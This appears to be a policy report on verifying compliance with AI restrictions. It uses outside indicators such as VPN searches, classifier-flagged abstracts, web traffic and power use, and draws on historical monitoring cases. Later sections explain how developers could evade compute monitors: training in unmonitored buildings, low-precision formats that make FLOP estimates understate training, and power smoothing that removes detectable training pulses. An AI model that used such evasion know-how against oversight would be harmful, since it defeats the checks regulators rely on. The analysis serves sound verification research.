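The Italian data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, citing privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy until April 28. Outsiders had no count of the Italians who kept using it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) looked instead for an effect on programmers' work. They used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which keeps a public, timestamped record of much of their activity. If programmers relied on ChatGPT and lost it, their output should have fallen in Italy but not elsewhere.

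The study compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Subtracting the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing finished software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. But this was the only statistically significant result among eight (four measures of activity in two groups of users), so it could easily be chance.

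The earlier result did not hold in the larger study that replaced it, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024). *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

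Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, and estimated that output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15% among novices. They criticize the earlier work for covering only a few days. But they estimate a fall of 8.7% in the first week of the ban alone, so the length of the window can't fully explain the different results.

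Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude during the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues give later dates for both launches in Europe. This disagreement affects whether output can show compliance, because a programmer who could switch to a rival chatbot might obey the ban without producing less.

Even a precise estimate of output would not measure adherence, because it combines three unknowns:

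change in output = share who used ChatGPT × share of those who stopped × effect of stopping

If half of Italian programmers used ChatGPT before the ban, a 6.4% fall in output could mean that all of these users stopped and each lost about 13% of their output, or that half of them stopped and each lost about 26%. No change in output could mean that nobody stopped, or that stopping made no difference.

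Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people in Italy were getting around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and Tor hides a user's location by passing traffic through several other computers. They compared Italy with an estimate, built from data on other EU countries, of what would have happened there without the ban. Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on Google's relative 100-point scale on the first working day, and 21 points above it on average over the week. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary ones hardly changed.

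These figures show that some Italians wanted to get around the block, but not how many did. Google's scale doesn't show how many people searched, and the researchers had no daily data on VPN use. The searches faded within days, which could mean that people had found a working VPN or that they had given up.

### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not offer it

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. Early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists in restricted countries used it anyway. They took abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart, partly from words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They then ran it on preprints, which are papers posted online before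 peer review. By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access.

Some of those flags are mistakes. The flagged share depends on the true share in this way:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

In tests, the classifier detected 93% to 96% of polished abstracts and wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of the others, depending on the preprint server. Correcting for these errors using the midpoints, 94.5% and 3%, gives estimated true shares of about 21% for China and 9% for countries with access, so classifier error of this size doesn't explain the gap.

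It matters much more for the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, which Bao and colleagues analyzed separately because ChatGPT had no major public rival yet. They found no significant difference in use between restricted and other countries. But the classifier flagged only about 3% of biomedical preprints in that period, barely more than the 2% it had flagged before ChatGPT existed. With so little use to detect, the lack of a difference is weak evidence that the restriction failed. On one preprint server, use was significantly lower in restricted countries, by 2.9 percentage points, when each paper was assigned to its last author's country, so the restriction may have initially delayed use.

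The error rates also come from abstracts that the researchers polished with six prompts of their own, and scientists may have asked for something else, such as a translation. The method also misses scientists who use ChatGPT only to write code. Scientists who aren't native English speakers have more reason to polish their abstracts, so Bao and colleagues also compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still about 2 points higher in the restricted ones. They concluded that the restriction was ineffective in science. There is good evidence that many scientists got around it, but weaker evidence that it didn't reduce use at all, since China and South Korea differ in more than access to ChatGPT.

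Repeating the study today with the same classifier would be less reliable. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in abstracts after March and April 2024, about when researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Other telltale words kept becoming more common, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style that reviews this literature. Some scientists may now edit out the known words, and others may have picked up the style without using a chatbot.

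Liang (2025) estimates the share of machine-modified text in a whole body of papers rather than judging individual papers, and finds up to 22% in computer science. But this estimate also relies on word frequencies, and neither method identifies which model produced the text, as would be necessary if a restriction covered only one model.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used a more direct indicator, the models that scientists report using in their research, in papers through June 2026. Among papers from Chinese institutions that used a single family of models, an estimated 37% used a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and 15% used another open-weight model. The remaining 48% or so used proprietary models, which generally run on the developer's servers. OpenAI's GPT models are the most common family in such papers worldwide, so some of these Chinese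 papers probably used a model that OpenAI doesn't offer in China.

The use of a restricted model in a Chinese paper is not necessarily a violation. Dunivin counts a paper as Chinese if either its first or its last author works in China, so a co-author abroad may have run the model legally. The count may also miss violations, because a scientist who broke the rules has a reason not to name the model.

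### Visits, downloads and tokens

Commercial data on AI use are more current than published papers, but each source covers only part of that use.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits | Visits to a chatbot's site through a browser | Apps, other companies' software, models on users' own machines |
| App downloads | New installations | Whether existing users stop |
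| Downloads of model weights | Copies taken from a public site | Who runs the model, and how much |
| Token-routing services | Text passing through one intermediary | Requests sent directly to the developer |

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) has the widest set of web-traffic figures, based on estimates by the analytics company Similarweb for 135 countries. Monthly visits to the main American and Chinese chatbots rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. The figures also show a clear shift after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months, then fell to about 7% by August.

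But the web traffic figures leave out requests made through a programming interface (API), which lets other software use a model directly. API use accounted for about 28% of OpenAI's projected revenue at the end of 2024 and about 85% of Anthropic's. If both companies withdrew from a country, web traffic would be a reasonable way to check OpenAI's withdrawal but a poor way to check Anthropic's.

Token-routing data cover some of this API use. OpenRouter passes requests from software to many companies' models and publishes how many tokens each model handles. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese models' share of the tokens OpenRouter sent to open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. An analyst who looked only at web visits would have missed most of that shift. But OpenRouter's users are mainly developers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, reports spending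 by continent and tokens by language, which is too coarse to check a ban in one country. About 5% of tokens were in Simplified Chinese, but those users could have been anywhere.

South Korea's action against DeepSeek shows that download counts can be a misleading measure of use. In February 2025, the country's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended. One market research firm had estimated about 1.2 million Korean users in late January, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. Nover's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reported that the website stayed accessible. Downloads could therefore fall to zero, in full compliance with the order, while over a million people kept using the chatbot.

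Other DeepSeek bans cover too few people to be tested with national data. The Dutch government barred civil servants from using the app, and Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) lists similar measures elsewhere. Several US agencies and states banned it from government devices, according to The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices*. If 100,000 officials stopped using a chatbot with 5 million users in their country, traffic might fall by 2%.

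DeepSeek's traffic was changing by more than that anyway. Tech Edition (2025) reported that visits to its website had been falling by 9.6% a month since March 2025. Many people who left its chatbot moved to one from Baidu, whose search app also offers DeepSeek's models. So visits to DeepSeek's site could fall without a ban while people kept using its models elsewhere.

### Provider, user and state

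A deployment restriction can require a provider not to offer a model, users not to use it, or a state to enforce the rule. Italy's order applied to OpenAI, the provider. If anything, the jump in VPN searches suggests that OpenAI complied, since Italians would not have needed a VPN if OpenAI had not blocked access.

Network traffic can be better evidence of what a provider did. TikTok shut down its American service in January 2025 because of a US law. *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)* (2025), by the network company Cloudflare, reports that traffic from the US network of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, fell by as much as 95%. A fall that steep at the announced time is strong evidence that the provider switched the service off. The remaining 5% doesn't prove a violation, because a company's network can carry more than one service.

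The Chinese case is harder to judge. Bao and colleagues describe a market in ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and intermediary servers that appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch. The 22% figure would be compatible with perfect compliance if OpenAI had promised only to refuse customers in China, but it would show that OpenAI had failed if it had promised that nobody there would use ChatGPT.

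A provider might also know about the workarounds and tolerate them. OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024 after it kept detecting API traffic from China, so it had evidence that outsiders lacked. Counting abstracts polished with AI can't show whether a provider ignored such traffic or was fooled by its users, though the provider's internal records might.

Whether the state complied is a separate question, which depends on what it promised. China had its own restrictions on ChatGPT, and widespread use by Chinese scientists suggests that the government enforced them loosely, at least in universities. If China had promised other countries to prevent that use, loose enforcement might have been a breach, but not if it had promised only to pass a law.

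### Use inside the company

All of these indicators depend on a model reaching the public. If a developer kept a model secret and had its own staff use it for research or programming, outsiders would see no visits, downloads or routed tokens. Public data would therefore show no violation of a rule against using a model internally before safety tests, whether or not the company followed the rule.

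The alternative is to account for all of a company's computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes this a separate goal from checking the uses that a company declares, and treats open-source information as only a supplement to monitoring hardware and staff. An outsider without such access could try subtraction:

internal compute = total compute − compute for customers

Revenue gives a rough estimate of the last term, the compute used to serve customers. Dividing revenue by the price per token gives the number of tokens sold. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the figure for training, so multiplying the tokens sold by twice the number of parameters gives the compute in FLOP.

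Each step is uncertain. Developers often don't publish the size of their models, free users bring in no revenue, and a subscriber pays the same for ten questions as for a thousand. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, so the same revenue could mean four to six times as many tokens. Website visits are an even worse measure, since one visit can be a single question or hours of use.

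Suppose an outsider estimates that half of a company's computing serves customers, and the estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The true share is then between 33% and 75%, which leaves 25% to 67% for internal use. That range is too wide to check a 40% cap on research, even if total computing were known exactly. Finding one forbidden project would be harder still, because a month-long training run of 10^25 FLOP would use only about 1% of the computing at a company with a million H100-equivalents.

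The comparison could still expose a very large false claim. If a company said that a new site with 100,000 chips was only serving customers, but its revenue, visits and routed tokens had barely changed, outsiders would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as a price cut or a free service that used more computing, and audited figures on its computing would help test that explanation.

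## The record of outside indicators in other agreements

Comparing declarations with an independent total has exposed a false declaration before. In 2018, scientists concluded from air samples that someone was still producing CFC-11, a gas that every country had agreed to give up. Outside indicators have worked less well under other agreements, for reasons that also matter for AI.

### A banned gas in the air

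Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The gas destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to end production by 2010. Governments report their production to a UN office, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006.

CFC-11 has no significant natural source, and according to the Associated Press (2018) it stays in the air for about 50 years. Scientists can therefore draw up a physical budget, a sum that the declared figures have to match:

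yearly change in the air = emissions − destruction

In the mid-2010s, CFC-11 made up roughly 230 parts per trillion of the air. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used an average lifetime of 57.5 years, at which natural processes destroy about 4 parts per trillion a year. Without emissions, the concentration would have fallen by that much. It fell by only 1 part per trillion a year, so emissions must have been adding about 3.

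Some emissions were expected, because foam in old buildings and equipment leaks the gas for decades. This store held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008, and the leaks should have shrunk as it emptied. But the gas's concentration, which fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, fell by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes. If the reported production was accurate, the share of the store escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, which they considered improbable.

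A change in air circulation was another possible explanation, but in the team's computer models it could account for at most half of the apparent increase. Other measurements also pointed to a new source. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if northern emissions had risen. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013.

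A global total isn't enough to tell which country emissions came from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They explain in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution had reached the stations. The plumes came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby Chinese provinces. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise, which was roughly half of the global increase.

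The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019, emissions from the region had returned to about their earlier level.

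The first paper appeared more than five years after emissions began to rise. That was probably soon enough to prevent a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, but a frontier training run would have ended long before then.

### A budget for computing

A similar sum for a data center would be

capacity of the chips = declared work + idle capacity + undeclared work

This equation is true by definition, but outsiders can't measure the idle capacity, so they can't calculate the undeclared work. If a company declares work that fills 60% of its chips' capacity, the other 40% could have been idle or used to train a secret model. For CFC-11, the corresponding unknown was the leakage from old foam, and scientists knew enough about foam to rule out a sudden doubling. Nobody outside a company has comparable knowledge of how busy its chips are.

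A computation is also hard to detect afterward, because it leaves no lasting substance behind. A station that opened in 2016 could still have measured CFC-11 that escaped in 2014, whereas the heat from a training run is gone within hours. The finished model remains, but its weights fit on a storage drive. Apart from the model, an investigator would depend on records that somebody happened to keep, such as satellite images or electricity bills.

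AI chips last for years and are scarce, so they are the closest equivalent in AI to a persistent gas. But outside estimates of the world's chip stock are uncertain by millions of H100-equivalents. The stock is also growing fast. A 25% increase in CFC-11 emissions stood out because emissions had been nearly constant for a decade, whereas the chip stock grows by 25% in about two and a half months at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

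Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was also easier to check because countries had declared almost no production. Scientists only had to show that a substantial amount was taking place. The closest equivalent among limits on AI would be a complete shutdown of a data center.

### Uranium plants that no longer stand out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the declared sites. Finding undeclared sites is harder. Such a site could be an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. This isotope can fuel a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb.

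Early uranium enrichment plants were enormous. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, on the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which covered 44 acres under a single roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. By the 1960s, engineers could build a plant with gas centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders) that fitted in a school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator and produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year.

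In Physics Today (2008), Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp explain why centrifuge plants are harder to detect than diffusion plants. A diffusion stage changes the ratio of the two uranium isotopes by at most 0.4%, so large compressors have to push the gas through thousands of stages. Even an early centrifuge changes the ratio by 20% to 50%, so 30 to 40 stages are enough to enrich uranium for a weapon. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square meter. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly the same as a building that serves food, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. Very little gas escapes from a centrifuge plant because most of the pipes operate below atmospheric pressure. Detectors can't find the traces from more than a few kilometers away, so an inspector would already need to know roughly where the plant was.

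Iran received its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 and kept the program secret for more than 15 years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that an Iranian opposition group exposed the program in 2002, and that IAEA inspections then found Iran in violation of its obligations. The long delay is weaker evidence against outside indicators than it seems, because the enrichment tests that Iran later admitted were small and took place in 1999 and 2002, so Iran had no working plant to detect for most of those years. The figures for power per square meter are better evidence.

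Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concluded that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that a secret program would be enormously difficult to detect. In MIT News' *Explained*, he nevertheless proposed cheap detectors for a distinctive dust that forms when uranium gas leaks. Weather data could then narrow the search to a few buildings, which inspectors could ask to see inside. But according to the review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), nobody had yet deployed a robust system of this kind, and long-term verification would probably have to rely on other methods because countermeasures are possible.

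Large AI data centers still resemble the Oak Ridge diffusion plant more than a centrifuge plant. The 10-megawatt site of 2,000 square meters described earlier uses 5,000 watts per square meter, half as much as a diffusion plant and about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant. The resemblance to Oak Ridge would weaken if developers came to need far less compute for a dangerous model. The equivalent change in uranium enrichment, from diffusion plants to centrifuge plants, took about 20 years.

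A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can feed its product back through the same machines and begin making weapons-grade uranium within days, with no change to the building. A plant sized to fuel one commercial reactor could supply dozens of weapons a year. Wood, Glaser and Kemp worry that a country could make this switch before other governments had time to respond, even with IAEA inspectors visiting the plant. AI chips that serve customers can likewise switch to training, and AI data centers have no such inspectors. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) did find that procedures existed to verify declared nuclear stocks at declared sites with high confidence.

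### Air monitors with a published timetable

U.S. air-quality rules show what can happen when people know when they will be monitored. The Clean Air Act requires every county to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and, if it keeps failing, may lose federal highway money.

The evidence comes from filters that staff have to collect and then analyze in a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites collect a sample only once every six days, which costs about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily sampling. It publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

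Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a second indicator to measure pollution on the other five days. A NASA satellite passes over the country at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Zou compared its readings near 1,193 sites on sampling days and other days from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on the days without sampling, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends.

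Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap has no obvious innocent explanation. Zou also found no such gap around sites that sampled every day. When the EPA retired a six-day monitor, the gap around it closed, because pollution rose on the former sampling days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on those days without making up for it on the others. The true level of pollution was therefore close to what the satellite measured on unsampled days.

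An average error of 1.6% would rarely matter, but the gap was over 7% in the month after a county's particle level had exceeded the annual standard of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, when accuracy mattered most. If a gap of that size lasted, a county with a real level of 16 would have a measured level just under 15 and pass.

Zou's data can't show who arranged the cuts. Factories rarely see the latest monitoring results, but local governments do, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a sampling day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232, so the warnings probably explain just part of the gap.

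Sampling more often seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at some sites far from any daily monitor. But a full schedule does not protect against an operator who has an interest in the result. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Hiring an outside firm may not solve this. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) found a clear drop in air pollution in Chinese cities around the time they signed other contracts with the firms that ran their monitoring stations.

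For AI, the risk depends on how quickly a developer can change the indicator. A developer can't remove cooling towers before each satellite pass, so images are fairly reliable evidence of a site's size. Heat and electricity use can change within minutes, so a thermal image taken at a predictable hour would be poor evidence that a site was keeping to a pause. A meter that ran continuously under someone else's control would be much better evidence.

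The EPA's schedule also went largely unexamined for decades. Researchers proposed the six-day cycle in 1972, and Zou calls the 2021 study the first retrospective evaluation of intermittent sampling. The study was possible only because a satellite had recorded the same pollution for another purpose. A monitor of AI data centers would need a similar second source to detect a developer adapting to the first, such as utility records to compare with thermal images.

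### Three inspections or seven

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the air and the oceans were detectable from outside a country's borders. The main indicator of an underground test was ground shaking, which earthquakes also cause.

Experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, studied how to verify a nuclear test ban in 1958. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they found that a large enough network of stations could identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons of explosive, and locate them to within about five miles. Events of one kiloton would be much harder to identify. Even at five kilotons, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look the same as an explosion, according to the experts' report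 as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, so someone would have to visit the site to tell which it was.

The negotiators couldn't agree on how many visits to allow. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, while the United States proposed 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again willing to consider two or three.

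Suppose 100 unexplained events occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. With seven visits they have a 7% chance of finding the test, and with three visits a 3% chance. If there are only 20 such events, the chances are 35% and 15%. In practice, inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, and a country planning a series of tests would run a greater risk of being caught. But seven visits would not have given close to certain detection, and the calculation doesn't show what chance of detection is high enough.

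The American government didn't want to present its number of inspections as a political choice. The US background paper *Geneva Test Ban Negotiations* rejected a Soviet proposal for a quota based on "a purely political decision". In January 1963 the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko complained that the United States was still tying the number of inspections to the number of unidentified events, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. But the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley (2026) concludes in *Proving the Negative* that both governments' numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept.

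That is mostly right, but seismology also had some influence. The Harvard Crimson argued at the time that recent advances in detection had made the American demand look unwarranted, and the methods kept improving. Innovations Report's *Great Progress Made by Seismologists in Identifying Violations of Nuclear Test Ban* describes a 2002 review by the seismologist Lynn Sykes of 72 questionable events since 1960. Sykes concluded that experts could by then identify virtually every event that might be a militarily significant explosion.

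Outside monitoring of AI would also reveal unexplained events. A site's power use might jump because of a forbidden training run, a popular new product or a batch of faster chips. Before signing an agreement, the parties would have to decide how many such cases inspectors could follow up and how many they would leave unexplained. The number of innocent cases would grow with the industry, whereas earthquakes don't become more common as an economy expands. Seismologists had 40 years to study the difference between earthquakes and explosions, neither of which changed in that time, while chips and training methods change every few years.

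Inspections would raise the same fear of spying. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size, and points out that each additional way of checking could reveal something of strategic value. Aggregate indicators reveal less, but they leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more intrusive checks.

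In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped trying to agree on a number of inspections. They left underground tests out of the treaty and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could verify compliance without inspections. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that the final negotiations took only ten days. Testing continued underground, and Shea's *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff*, an article for the CIA, describes how American intelligence had to pick out about a dozen Soviet tests a year from hundreds of seismic events. Governments could design an AI agreement in the same way, for instance by limiting only the very large data centers that satellites can find, but they would have to accept whatever happened in the smaller ones.

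## Why indicators stop tracking what they stand for

A monitor of AI training would have to rely on a relation between electricity and computing that can change within months. Some of that change is proxy drift, which requires no intent to deceive. For example, airlines flew near-empty planes in 2020, which made flight counts misleading. In evasion, by contrast, the developer breaks a limit and deliberately keeps the indicator at a level that looks compliant.

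### Goodhart's law

An indicator can also become less reliable because someone starts using it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

The regressional variant comes from random error and affects every imperfect indicator. Suppose a regulator inspects sites less often if their estimated power use is low. Some of those sites really do use little power, but others have estimates that are too low. If the errors vary as much as true power use does, a site estimated at 20% below average will typically be only 10% below it.

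The extremal variant occurs when selecting on an indicator pushes cases outside the range where it tracked its target. For example, a cap on electricity would favor the most efficient chips, so a formula based on older chips for converting electricity use into computing would underestimate how much computing a site does.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the relation between the indicator and what it stands for. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, show how this could happen with a power cap. Their employer, Meta, had a fixed 150-megawatt power supply for a data center that now holds 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. By planning for 960 watts per chip instead of the maximum 1,200, Meta could install more chips and get about 10% more computing from the same power. A regulator who capped a site's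 electricity to limit training would give the site's owner a reason to do the same.

In the adversarial variant, someone has different goals from the regulator. A developer that knew which buildings a monitor covered could train models in the others, much as US air pollution rose on unmonitored days.

The first three variants can affect even honest developers. Much of the drift would happen without a regulator, because companies already want more computing from each megawatt.

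### Operations per joule

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's peak efficiency as 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The H100's 8-bit figure assumes the usual doubling of speed from 16-bit to 8-bit operations. The figures below for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip are the preliminary peak speeds in Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet divided by 1,800 watts per chip, the data sheet's assumption for one version of the system.

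| Number format | H100, trillion operations per joule | Rubin, trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 8-bit | about 2.8 | 9.7 |
| 4-bit (training) | – | 19 |

At 16 bits, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. Most of the improvement comes from shorter number formats. On Rubin, going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic more than quadruples peak speed, so the old rule that halving the bits doubles the speed no longer holds.

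Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP on Rubin chips in 4-bit arithmetic. An outsider who assumed H100s, 16-bit arithmetic and the same utilization would calculate about 7 × 10^25 FLOP from the chips' electricity use. The run would appear below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP when it had actually used ten times that amount.

Actual training gains are smaller than these peak figures suggest, because chips also spend time moving data. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt. New number formats also spread slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028, while 4-bit training still has problems with stability. For several years, two developers with the same chips could therefore use different formats, and an outsider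 would have to ask each developer which one it uses.

Epoch AI's figure of 40% annual improvement gives a rough idea of how quickly a conversion would become inaccurate. If a site's equipment improved at that rate, the conversion would be off by 10% after three and a half months and by a factor of two after two years. In practice, a site's equipment improves in jumps, when the owner installs new chips.

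The relation between electricity use and computing can also change without new chips. After testing the GB200s, Meta raised their power limit from 960 to 1,020 watts, which gave about 2% more computing for 6% more power per chip. Cooling at the site used more electricity in summer, and for short periods cooling use exceeded what the planners had expected.

### Cheaper answers and blurred training

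The price of a given level of AI performance has also been falling rapidly. Nvidia projects in its data sheet that running one large model will cost a tenth as much per token on Rubin systems as on GB200 systems.

That is the cost of running a finished model, and it doesn't show that the compute needed to train one has fallen equally fast. Cheaper chips, better software and lower profit margins can all reduce the price of an answer, and so can extra training. Training compute grows with both parameters and training tokens, while the compute per answer grows only with parameters. A developer that halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as many tokens therefore doubles the training compute but halves the compute per answer. The smaller model may perform as well as the larger one because it has learned from more text.

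Training methods also improve, which lowers the compute needed for a given capability. A 10^26 FLOP run is no harder to detect as a result, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement would have to lower its threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, and smaller runs are harder to find. The proposals they compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One would start monitoring at 16 H100s, a cluster more than 600 times smaller than the 10-megawatt sites that satellite images can reliably reveal.

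Much of modern training also looks like use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. Suppose the developer updates the model on only one attempt in eight. The model then generates eight tokens for each token used in an update. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and updating on one takes six, so by this count inference accounts for 16 of every 22 operations, or 73%.

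The EU guidelines count generating private synthetic data as training compute, so work that counts toward a legal threshold can have the same power pattern as answering customers' queries. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data center power systems, also predicts that AI data centers will increasingly combine training, fine-tuning and inference at the same site.

Growth in use makes the baseline harder to set. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models on multi-step tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. An outsider who used the previous year's ratio to estimate how much computing served customers could therefore be far off.

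### Why grid operators want the pulse gone

The regular swings in a large training run's power use are useful to a monitor, but they can damage the power grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, found that the swings in one large run were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines and groups of generators can resonate at such rates, which amplifies the swings. Large training runs could cause bigger oscillations than a faulty generating unit in Florida did in January 2019. Those oscillations were about 200 megawatts and stopped only when operators disconnected the unit.

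Some utilities therefore limit the swings. The *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) from California ISO, which operates most of the state's grid, surveys the rules elsewhere. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, requires variations of less than 10 megawatts over four to six seconds. Long Island's power authority allows no more than 10 megawatts of fluctuation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues' detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, entirely within that range. California has not yet chosen its own limit.

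A fixed megawatt limit on power swings removes most of the signal from the largest runs. If power swings by 30%, a 10-megawatt limit forces a 100-megawatt run to cut its swing from 30 megawatts to 10, or by two-thirds, and a 1-gigawatt run to cut its swing from 300 megawatts to 10, or by 97%. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half of the pulse in a narrow band lowered detection by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the detector's range reduced detection to between 45% and 63%.

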